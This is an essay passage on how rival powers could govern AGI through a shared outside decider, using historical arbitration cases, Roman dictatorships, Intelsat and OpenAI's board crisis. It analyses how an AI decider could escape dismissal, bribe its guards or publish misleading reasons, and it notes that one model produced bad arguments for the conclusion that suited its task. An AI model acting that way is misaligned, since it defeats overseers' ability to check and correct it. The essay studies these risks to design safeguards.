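MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue between the two countries to stay modest, with experts comparing how they test models and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, and neither side trading concessions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, and the analyst Paul Triolo hope for more. McGuire favours agreements that would place some limits on AI development in both countries, and Triolo proposes red lines and a mechanism for managing crises. None of these plans would require either government to obey an outsider's ruling.

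The clearest shared principle is that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed in November 2024. Neither country made its policy conditional on the other's, so the statement avoided the commitment problem and created no obligation. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, suggest persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. They also warn that the two countries lack trust and good ways to verify each other's claims about such weapons. An AI enforcer that could fire nuclear missiles would contradict this principle, and the proposed extension would also rule out giving it control of other strategic weapons.

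The same collection rejects any "G2" arrangement in which China and the United States govern AI for everyone. A decider appointed by those two alone would be open to the same objection from every other country its rulings affected.

Instead of a single decider, rivals might accept a treaty like the draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and its treaty would forbid building it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. About thirty models had already used ten times that many by 2025. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

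Under the draft, an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A technical body would do the daily work, but either council member could veto its decisions. The closest the draft comes to a single decider is the technical body's director-general, who could change important limits alone in an emergency, for up to thirty days. A member could withdraw after giving twelve months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence.

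Unanimity makes sense for approving dangerous projects because it stops most harmful ones, although it also blocks many good ones. It is harder to justify for enforcement. The council approves short-notice inspections and rules on violations, and if those decisions always required unanimity, either power could block a finding against itself.

The draft therefore also lets signatories act without the council's prior consent. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility. The council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If many states eventually joined and each judged the evidence for itself, the unilateralist's curse would apply, because the state most convinced of a violation would decide whether an attack took place.

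## When states gave a decision to one outside authority, and when they refused

Governments have often let an outsider settle disputes between them, usually over borders or debts, but almost never when their own survival was at stake. They came closest to doing so in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority.

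### Atomic energy in 1946

The proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. A group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work. They thought that inspectors alone could not stop countries from building bombs in secret. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their alternative, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own every uranium mine and do all the work that could lead to weapons. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority. The consultants wrongly believed that this fuel could be made useless for bombs.

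The report also provided for the possibility that the authority would collapse. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if governments seized the plants on their territory. This would make joining less dangerous for a country that doubted the arrangement would last.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and made its terms harsher. In June 1946 he presented his version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no permanent member of the Security Council could block. Australia's external affairs minister, Evatt, cabled home Baruch's demand that there be "no veto to protect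 those who violate their solemn agreements" (*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). Baruch also left most mining to private companies and wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. The United States would have disarmed almost at once, with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets early and the United States would have disarmed last.

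In public, the two sides argued mostly about the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it despite a veto in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had emphasized the veto so heavily that he had little room to compromise. A decider's formal right to punish a great power adds little if the only effective punishment is a war that rival powers could start anyway.

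The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Wallace compared the Soviet Union to a card player whose two cards were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, it would have to show both cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Inspections could not easily fix this, because any thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

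The Soviet side also feared capture. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the delegation, warned that the United States would probably control any international authority in practice, since it and its allies dominated the United Nations.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them leverage over Moscow. By August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

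In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan needed Soviet consent to take effect, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a refusal. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons worldwide rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Some Americans proposed forcing the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan while the United States still could. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted to give Moscow a choice between accepting the plan and having its atomic facilities bombed. His proposal is a clear example of the commitment problem, in which the stronger side is tempted to attack before its lead disappears.

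Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have produced an agreement. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or, as one historian has speculated, Stalin's death in 1945. They have much more evidence about American thinking than about Soviet thinking. Still, the two governments' reasons for refusing would apply to any rivals who had to expose their defences before they could be sure they could trust the decider.

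### The Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile had less to lose in their dispute over Picton, Lennox and Nueva, three small islands near the southern tip of South America. Hardly anyone lived there, but whoever owned the islands could claim a large area of sea, possibly reaching well into the Atlantic.

A 1902 treaty made the British Crown the arbitrator of disputes between Argentina and Chile. By 1971 this was awkward, because Argentina had a dispute with Britain over the Falkland Islands. The two countries therefore agreed that five judges from the International Court of Justice would decide the case. The Crown could accept or reject their decision but could not change it. In 1977 the judges gave all three disputed islands to Chile, the Queen approved the award, and Argentina had nine months to comply.

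In January 1978 Argentina's military government declared the award void. It accused the judges of misrepresenting its arguments and ruling on matters outside their mandate. Argentina had helped choose the judges and agreed in advance to obey their decision, but nobody could make it comply.

Both countries mobilised, and Argentina planned to seize islands in the area on 22 December 1978. Bad weather delayed the operation, and Argentina called it off after Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy. In January 1979 the two countries asked the Pope to mediate and promised not to use force in the meantime.

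As a mediator, the Pope could only propose terms. At the end of 1980 he suggested that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share rights in much of the surrounding sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina did not. Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, and its military government fell the following year. The elected government that replaced it put a settlement to an advisory referendum in November 1984, and more than 80 per cent of voters approved. A few days later the two countries signed the treaty, which left Chile the islands and gave Argentina most of the disputed waters. Even then, the Argentine Senate approved it by only one vote.

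The Pope's proposal bound nobody, yet it helped end a dispute that a binding award had nearly turned into a war. It helped partly because the negotiators could trade the islands against the open sea, most of which lay outside the judges' mandate, and partly because two largely Catholic countries could make concessions to the Pope that would have been humiliating to make to each other. But the settlement also depended on a change of government in Argentina that had nothing to do with the mediation, and it is hard to say whether the Pope would have succeeded without that change.

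He may have helped most by giving both sides a respectable reason to wait. The mediation lasted almost six years, and neither side lost much by leaving the question open that long. Two powers racing for a decisive lead could not count on a delay doing them so little harm.

### The Rainbow Warrior

In July 1985 French secret agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour to stop it from leading a protest against French nuclear tests. The explosions killed a photographer, Fernando Pereira. New Zealand caught two of the agents, Alain Mafart and Dominique Prieur, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. France wanted them back and began obstructing imports from New Zealand, whose farmers depended heavily on sales to Europe.

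In June 1986 France and New Zealand asked the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to settle their whole dispute, and agreed in advance to obey his ruling. He ruled in less than three weeks. France had to apologise, pay New Zealand 7 million dollars and stop opposing certain New Zealand exports to Europe. New Zealand had to hand over the agents, who would spend three years at a French military base on Hao, an island in Polynesia. They could leave early only if both governments agreed. Any later dispute about these terms would go to arbitration.

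By most accounts the two governments had worked out much of this before he ruled. If so, he did little to find the right answer, but his ruling let each government accept terms it would have had trouble conceding directly to the other. New Zealand's prime minister, for example, had said that the agents were not for sale.

France apologised, paid and received the agents. In December 1987 it flew Mafart to Paris for medical treatment, without New Zealand's consent, and did not send him back to Hao. In May 1988 it brought home Prieur, who was pregnant and whose father was dying, and did not send her back either.

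New Zealand took France to arbitration. In April 1990 a three-member tribunal found that France had seriously broken its obligations. It excused Mafart's departure, because he needed medical care, but not France's failure to return him. It held that France had no right to remove Prieur. By then the three years had run out, so the majority concluded that it could no longer order the agents back to the island. The tribunal treated its public finding against France as the main remedy and recommended that France pay 2 million dollars into a fund for friendly relations between the two countries.

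France carried out the parts of the ruling that it could complete at once, but broke the part that required three years of compliance. A division of space would depend almost entirely on such lasting obligations. The tribunal also ruled late, upholding New Zealand's complaint nine months after the agents' term would have ended. The tribunal in José Bustani's case likewise ruled when his successor was already in office.

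### Brčko

The 1995 Dayton peace agreement, which ended the Bosnian war, divided the country into two largely self-governing parts: the Federation, mainly for Bosniaks and Croats, and the Serb-majority Republika Srpska. The negotiators could not agree on which part should get Brčko, a river port in the narrow northern corridor joining the two halves of Republika Srpska. Most of the town's people before the war were Bosniaks and Croats, and Serb forces had driven many of them out. Giving the town to the Federation would cut Republika Srpska in two, but giving it to Republika Srpska would reward the expulsions.

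The parties left the question to three arbitrators. Each side named one, and when they could not agree on the third, the president of the International Court of Justice appointed Roberts Owen, an American lawyer who had taken part in the Dayton talks. Under the rules, a majority would decide, and if there was none, Owen's decision would be final.

This clause gave Owen more freedom than an ordinary presiding arbitrator has. If he had needed a majority, he would have had to win over one side's arbitrator, who could have demanded a better deal for that side in return. Because he could rule alone, the principals had in effect appointed a single decider and two advisers. The drawback was that the decision depended on the judgement of one man, whose country had led the peace talks and had troops nearby.

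Owen needed the power to decide alone, because the other two arbitrators did not sign the first award in February 1997. That award postponed the final decision and placed the town under an international supervisor. Owen postponed the decision again in March 1998, so both sides knew that their conduct, including whether they let refugees return, might affect the result.

The final award, in March 1999, gave the town to neither side. It turned the whole pre-war municipality into a self-governing district that formally belonged to both sides but that neither would control. The tribunal kept the power to change the award, and warned that if one side seriously obstructed it, the district might go to the other. Owen could therefore still punish disobedience after his last major decision, which a decider with only one ruling to make could not do.

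Serb leaders protested, and the prime minister of Republika Srpska, Milorad Dodik, announced his resignation, which he later withdrew. But both sides complied. The district began work in 2000, and the supervisor suspended his role in 2012. NATO troops were in the area throughout the arbitration, so neither side could have taken the town by force without confronting them.

### The High Representative in Bosnia

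The Dayton agreement also created a High Representative to oversee its civilian side, and gave that official final authority in the country to interpret the civilian terms. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that support the agreement, oversees the office, and the council's Steering Board chooses the High Representative. At a meeting in Bonn in December 1997, the council endorsed a broad reading of the mandate that let the High Representative impose laws when Bosnian politicians failed to agree and dismiss officials who obstructed the peace.

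The council and the High Representative interpreted the original agreement as already granting these Bonn powers, and the Bosnian parties never signed a new one. This shows how far a decider can extend its own powers if it has the final say on what its mandate means.

High Representatives used their powers to give the country a common flag, a currency and number plates that did not reveal where a driver came from. These helped the country function, and Bosnian politicians would probably have taken many years to agree on some of them. In 1999 Carlos Westendorp dismissed the elected president of Republika Srpska. In 2004 Paddy Ashdown removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day over the failure to arrest Radovan Karadžić, whom a UN tribunal wanted for war crimes. In 2022 Christian Schmidt changed the electoral rules just after the polls had closed. Xinhua's *International body fails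 to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) reports that leaders in Republika Srpska criticized his electoral changes.

Bosnian institutions could do little to restrain the High Representative. From 2000 the Constitutional Court reviewed laws that the High Representative imposed, treating them as if parliament had passed them. But officials who lost their posts had no real appeal. The court ruled in 2006 that Bosnia had to provide one, but the next year the High Representative issued an order blocking any such proceedings. The European Court of Human Rights declined to hear complaints from a group of dismissed officials, reasoning that the United Nations was responsible, not Bosnia. In practice, only the governments on the Steering Board could restrain a High Representative, mainly by choosing someone else or withdrawing their support.

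Milorad Dodik, by then president of Republika Srpska, tested how far the office could still enforce its decisions. In 2023 Schmidt annulled two laws that Republika Srpska's assembly had passed to escape his rulings and those of the Constitutional Court. He also made it a crime to defy a High Representative's decisions. Dodik signed the laws anyway. In February 2025 the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The assembly responded the next day with a law barring the state's courts and police from operating in Republika Srpska. An appeal court confirmed the sentence that August, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Dodik then paid a fine instead of going to prison.

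Dodik lost his office, but an ally who promised to continue his policies narrowly won the election to replace him. Republika Srpska repealed several of the disputed laws in October 2025, the same month the United States lifted its sanctions on him. According to Security Council Report, the sanctions were lifted after months of quiet diplomacy, and the American government described the move as a response to Republika Srpska's steps. Tension fell, but a bargain with Washington seems to have contributed at least as much as the conviction.

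By 2026 the governments behind the office no longer agreed about it. Schmidt announced his resignation in May. *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (Glas Slavonije, 2026) reports that he acted under pressure from the Trump administration. In June the Steering Board could not agree on a successor. *Europe and US clash over name* (Spahic, 2026) reports that the United States, backed by Italy and some non-European members, insisted on Antonio Zanardi Landi, but other European members would not accept him.

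The board then named Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative from 1 July, and hoped to fill the post within two weeks. Its announcement, the OHR's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026), puts him under the board's "political guidance", so he seems more like an agent than a trustee who uses independent judgement. According to Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026), he was still in the acting role in early December, and consultations about a successor were continuing.

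Some governments also dispute who may choose the decider. China and Russia never recognised Schmidt. According to Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026), Russia argues that the Dayton agreement provides for no acting High Representative and that the Security Council must approve any appointment. The agreement evidently left the procedure unclear, since governments are still arguing about it three decades later.

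The High Representative's legal powers have not changed, but Šajinović (2026) argues in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* that the next holder of the office will have no real power without joint backing. This is probably right, since the office has no troops of its own. The European Union's force in Bosnia has firmer support. On 30 October the Security Council voted unanimously to let it stay for another year, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026).

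Closing the office is also difficult. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reports that the European Union and the United States want it to close eventually. Western governments have traditionally refused to set a date until Bosnia meets five objectives and two conditions set by the council. China complains that powers meant for an emergency are becoming permanent. Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, has proposed a last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). An expiry date in the original mandate would have forced the governments to consider when to close the office much sooner, though perhaps before the country was ready.

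### What made the parties obey

| Case | What a party could lose | Outside force behind the ruling | Room to exit | Whether anyone could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Its main weapon, or the secrecy protecting its own programme | Other members' threat of war | Refuse to join | A country could rebuild bombs but not recover its secrets |
| Beagle Channel | Three islands and the sea around them | None | Argentina rejected the award | Yes, by a new treaty |
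| *Rainbow Warrior* | Money, prestige and custody of two agents | None | France brought the agents home | Partly, but not the missed detention |
| Brčko | A town and a vital corridor | NATO troops | Almost none | Yes, the tribunal could change it |
| High Representative | Control over laws and public offices | NATO troops, later an EU force | Defiance, at the risk of dismissal or prosecution | Mostly, by later laws and decisions |

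Argentina rejected the Beagle Channel award and prepared for war over three nearly empty islands, while Republika Srpska accepted the Brčko award even though it lost control of the corridor joining its two halves. The size of the stakes therefore does not explain who obeyed. The clearest difference is that only the Brčko award had an enforcer, in the form of foreign troops. Post-AGI powers would be in Argentina's position unless they had built an enforcer stronger than themselves.

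States were also more willing to agree when they could easily exit. Argentina and France could accept arbitration partly because a bad ruling would not leave them helpless. The Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union much less protection, since the Soviets could not have taken back what early inspections revealed. Principals who want a decider that nobody can defy will probably face harder negotiations over its mandate.

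Most of these arrangements also allowed decisions to be delayed or revised. Argentina and Chile negotiated a different division of the sea after the award failed, Owen waited two years before deciding who would govern Brčko, and later High Representatives lifted many of the bans that earlier ones had imposed. A launch that nobody can recall does not allow this. The cases therefore give more support to a decider who can postpone a ruling or make a provisional one than to one who must settle the matter at once.

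Five hand-picked cases can't show how often such arrangements work. These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, while governments have obeyed many arbitral awards that few people remember. The two Bosnian cases also aren't independent, because they come from the same peace agreement and relied on the same troops. France was a nuclear power, but it risked only embarrassment, some money and discomfort for two officers. Only the Baruch Plan asked great powers to stake their survival on an outside authority. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading much into its outcome, because it was a single episode and one large shock might have changed the result.

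Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from the atomic bomb, some of which make agreement look harder now. Private companies do most AI work, which outsiders would find harder to detect than a nuclear test. A country also gains little from more bombs once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. But they think today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and have less sharply opposed interests.

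## Holding the decider to account when its acts cannot be undone

A decider backed by an enforcer as strong as the NATO troops in Brčko could make rival post-AGI powers comply with its decisions, but it might also be strong enough to stay in office after they dismissed it. If the powers keep the decider weak enough to dismiss, they can also ignore its decisions, as Argentina ignored the judges' ruling in the Beagle Channel case.

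Whether any level of strength avoids both problems depends on how many powers there are. Suppose n equal powers have one unit of force each, and that force simply adds up. The decider needs more than one unit to bind any single power. If one power captures it, the others can remove it only if they are stronger than those two combined. Writing D for the decider's force, the conditions are

D > 1 and D + 1 < n − 1

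so D must lie between 1 and n − 2. Twenty nations could choose anything between 1 and 18, and four powers anything between 1 and 2. For two or three powers no value works. The United States and China, acting alone, would therefore need some way to control their decider that did not depend on overpowering it.

### Who guards the guardians

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's 2007 Nobel lecture in economics, starts with the Roman poet Juvenal's doubt that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. Guards added to watch the first ones would raise the same doubt, and the number of guards is finite.

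Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves the rules allow, from the true game, which also contains the illegal moves people are able to make. People follow the rules when illegal moves would leave them worse off than legal ones. So besides setting out in the mandate how the decider ought to rule, the principals have to work out what would happen if it ruled on a forbidden subject or stayed on after its term.

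Hurwicz thinks the regress of guardians often stops in practice. Some safeguards are physical and need no guard, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he calls *intervenors*, follow the rules because they believe in them, and have enough power or standing to restrain others. Voters can act as the top level of guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption. Ambition can also lead officials to enforce the rules. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that also advanced their careers.

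Voters and ambitious prosecutors mostly act after the offence, and later punishment does little to deter a decider that makes only one ruling. Hurwicz's other suggestion, a circle of guards, fits better. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. The circle needs no fourth guard, provided that being watched keeps each one honest. A decider, a court and an appointing body could watch one another in this way. But the circle fails if guard 1 can bribe the other two for less than the treasure is worth, and a decider could offer a bribe as large as a share of the galaxy.

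### Limits on what the decider may do

A narrow mandate limits the damage one decider can cause. In 363 BC, according to the historian Livy, the Romans made Lucius Manlius dictator only to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a religious ceremony meant to end a plague. Manlius tried to raise an army for a war instead. The tribunes, whose job was to protect ordinary citizens from other officials, all opposed him until he resigned. The limit held because other people could say what his mandate covered and act on it. In Bosnia, by contrast, the High Representative had the final say on what his own mandate meant, and his powers grew. Principals should therefore let a separate court decide what the mandate covers and give it authority to stop a ruling that goes too far.

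The principals could also let the decider forbid projects but not order them. The decider could then launch nothing by itself, but it could still influence which projects go ahead. If there are eight plans for dividing space, a decider that rejects seven has chosen the eighth. It could also demand something in return for its consent.

If the decider publishes its reasons, outsiders can find mistakes before anyone acts on them. When a ruling on aerosols depends on a rainfall model, for example, climate scientists anywhere can check it. Favouritism is also easier to spot when the decider has to explain why it gave one country's harvests more weight than another's. But a decider can rule for one reason and publish a different one. Claude Mythos 5 produced bad arguments for the conclusion that suited its task, and a more capable system might produce convincing ones. Some reasons are also too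 dangerous to publish, such as those that reveal how to make a pathogen.

Critics need time to find flaws in what they read. Suppose an approval takes effect only after a waiting period, and each year gives critics a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden flaw. A five-year wait would expose 67 per cent of flawed approvals, and a ten-year wait 89 per cent. Waiting also gives courts time to rule. The tribunal that heard José Bustani's case ruled about fifteen months after his dismissal, which is fast enough if nothing irreversible can happen for two years. But a power that dislikes the decision might launch something of its own during the wait. Some threats also leave no time to wait, and if the mandate allows a shorter wait in emergencies, whoever can declare an emergency can weaken the safeguard.

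### What a veto costs

Someone must be able to stop a ruling during the wait. If the lone decider in the aerosol example is joined by a veto-holder who is equally accurate and judges independently, the two work like Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. Wrongful approvals of harmful proposals (V* = −1) fall from 16 to 2.5 per cent, but wrongful refusals of good ones (V* = +1) rise from 16 to 29 per cent.

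| Who must approve | Harmful proposal goes ahead | Good proposal is refused | Harmful proposal goes ahead if the decider is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider alone | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| Decider and one veto-holder | 2.5% | 29% | 16% |
| Decider and two veto-holders | 0.4% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Decider using two estimates, with a stricter standard | 2.5% | 19% | 100% |

The first veto removes about 13 percentage points of wrongful approvals and adds the same number of wrongful refusals. It is worth having if

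share of proposals that are harmful × loss from a wrongful launch > share that are good × loss from a wrongful refusal

If good and harmful proposals are equally common, a wrongful launch only has to be worse than a wrongful refusal. If nine in ten are good, a wrongful launch has to be more than nine times as bad.

A veto is easy to justify for many irreversible steps, because going ahead is final while a refusal only causes a delay. If the delay does a fiftieth as much harm as wrongly going ahead, the veto is worth having until good proposals outnumber harmful ones by fifty to one. The argument fails when refusal is also final, as it may be for a defence against an approaching disaster.

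Sponsors can get past a veto by resubmitting a proposal. If both bodies judge each attempt afresh, with new and independent errors, a harmful proposal submitted ten times has a 22 per cent chance of getting through. The chance would be 82 per cent with the decider alone. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with ten attempts in place of ten nations. Requiring sponsors to bring new evidence each time would reduce the risk.

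A second veto-holder is harder to justify. It reduces wrongful approvals by only another 2 percentage points and increases wrongful refusals by 11. If good and bad proposals are equally common, a second veto-holder is worth adding only if a wrongful approval is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

The last row of the table shows that a veto is an inefficient way to use a second opinion. A decider that averaged the two estimates and approved only projects scoring above 0.38 would launch harmful projects just as rarely and refuse fewer good ones. The main reason to have a separate veto-holder is therefore to guard against capture. If someone has captured the decider and it approves everything, the veto-holder still stops 84 per cent of harmful proposals. The comparison with a chess champion leaves out this benefit.

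The protection depends on the veto-holder's independence. If half the variance in each body's errors comes from a shared source, wrongful approvals fall only to about 6 per cent. If the veto-holder agrees to nine in ten decisions without reviewing them, wrongful approvals fall only to 14.5 per cent, and the principals may believe they are much safer than they are.

### Six months in Rome

An expiry date limits how long a decider can keep making decisions. In an emergency, a Roman consul could appoint a dictator with far greater powers than ordinary officials had, for a stated task and no more than six months. Many dictators left office sooner. Cincinnatus, in a story that is partly legend, defeated an invading army and returned to his farm after about two weeks. Rome appointed dozens of dictators over roughly three centuries, and the limit generally held.

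The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC, but in 82 BC Sulla took Rome with his own army, and a new law made him dictator with no time limit. He gave up the post voluntarily within about three years. Julius Caesar first held it for eleven days in 49 BC, and later received it for a year and then for ten years. Early in 44 BC he received it for life, and a group of senators murdered him within weeks.

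A term limit works only if the people who carry out the decider's orders stop obeying when the term ends. Early Roman dictators commanded citizens who expected to go home to their farms, and consuls and senators remained in place to take back control. But Sulla's and Caesar's soldiers relied on their commander for land and rewards. If a decider's enforcement were automated, the principals could design its satellites and weapons to reject its orders after a certain date unless the principals renewed its authority. This would resemble Hurwicz's tyre spikes, as long as the decider did not also maintain the satellites and weapons.

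Even a limit that holds does nothing about a single bad ruling. Six months is long enough to release an organism.

### Interim government on the Intelsat model

In January 2026, Forethought proposed an interim arrangement to allow more time to design a world government for the period after AGI. Nobody yet knows how to design one, and people should be able to do it better later, with AI's help. Until then, each member of the coalition building AGI would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes were allocated by population, a country could take over by creating digital citizens faster than the others.

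Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. The United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim terms in 1964, only two years after Congress authorised the project. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans.

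In return for its dominance of Intelsat, the United States promised to negotiate definitive terms later. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. By then Intelsat already had global coverage.

This is good evidence that a leading power can keep such a promise. But everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the Americans tried to prolong the interim terms as long as they could. A country that leads in AGI may expect its lead to grow, and it would then have less reason to accept a later loss of influence. By the renewal date, perhaps nobody will be able to hold it to the promise.

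Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to deal with this in a draft treaty. Its interim terms would end within five years of AGI arriving, and by 2045 at the latest. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founding members. To stop the United States from taking over, the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If technically feasible, each member would also hold part of the encrypted AI model, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

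Giving switches to nine governments makes an unnecessary shutdown more likely. If each has a 2 per cent chance of using its switch by mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 17 per cent. That may be acceptable, since people can restart a data centre, but it would be much less so once hospitals and power grids depended on the AI.

Fixed votes also don't prevent principals from competing for position before a renewal. In Tullock's contest, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of what is at stake. If a renewal reopens the division of everything, worth 100, they waste 50 between them. If the first agreement permanently guarantees 80 and the renewal reopens only 20, they waste 10. Principals could therefore reduce this waste by reopening less, but they would have less chance to correct a bad division.

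The default that applies until everyone agrees on new terms also matters. If the old terms continue, the members they favour will stall. If all authority lapses, every power can act alone again. A better default would keep the ban on irreversible steps but end the decider's authority to approve new ones, though someone would still have to enforce the ban.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

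OpenAI's board had clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive. The company began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control when the company added a profit-making arm in 2019 to attract investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with the directors (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Altman returned within five days. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had reported problems with his management to the board, yet she was the first to sign the employees' letter, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book about the company. Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired,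 also signed the letter. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove Altman, lost their board seats.

Much more came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors cited concerns about Altman's honesty and candour, and his "resistance to board oversight". Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe this was true. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman denied under oath that he had tried to deceive the board, and spoke of misunderstandings. Musk's lawyer questioned him about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, these included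 removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about OpenAI's shift towards profit and did not settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

Murati has since said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it. Both accounts may be right. The board could remove Altman on its own authority, but it could not run the company without employees who preferred him, and they could resist without breaking any rule. In Hurwicz's terms, the designers of the board's power had thought about the legal game and neglected the true one.

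The new testimony makes the directors' concerns look more serious than their brief 2023 statement did. A fuller explanation might have won them more support, although many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. The directors would have had a better chance with a successor the staff already accepted and an assurance that Microsoft would not hire everyone who left.

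Bustani's case shows the opposite weakness, because one powerful member gathered enough votes to remove an official who may have been doing his job. Principals therefore can't fix dismissal just by making it easier or harder. Requiring stated grounds and a quick outside review would help an official like Bustani, while having a replacement ready would help a board like OpenAI's. An AI decider has no staff who could walk out with it, but dismissing it could do just as much harm to principals who had let it run their defences or power supply. They would need to keep a substitute working throughout and sometimes use it.

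### The last judge

If the principals may be unable to dismiss a decider once it has started work, they can add a final check before it starts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and then act where those wishes largely agree. Before irrevocably starting it, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only let the AI proceed or stop it.

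Yudkowsky restricts the judge to one bit, approve or reject, because programmers who could edit the outcome would in effect be taking over the world. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the judge rejects the outcome, humanity is no worse off, and the programmers may try another design. But repeated rejections let the programmers control the outcome by choosing among plans. Picking one of three plans takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which Yudkowsky thinks is tolerable. Picking one of sixteen takes 4 bits, and he would then regard the programmers as incompetent.

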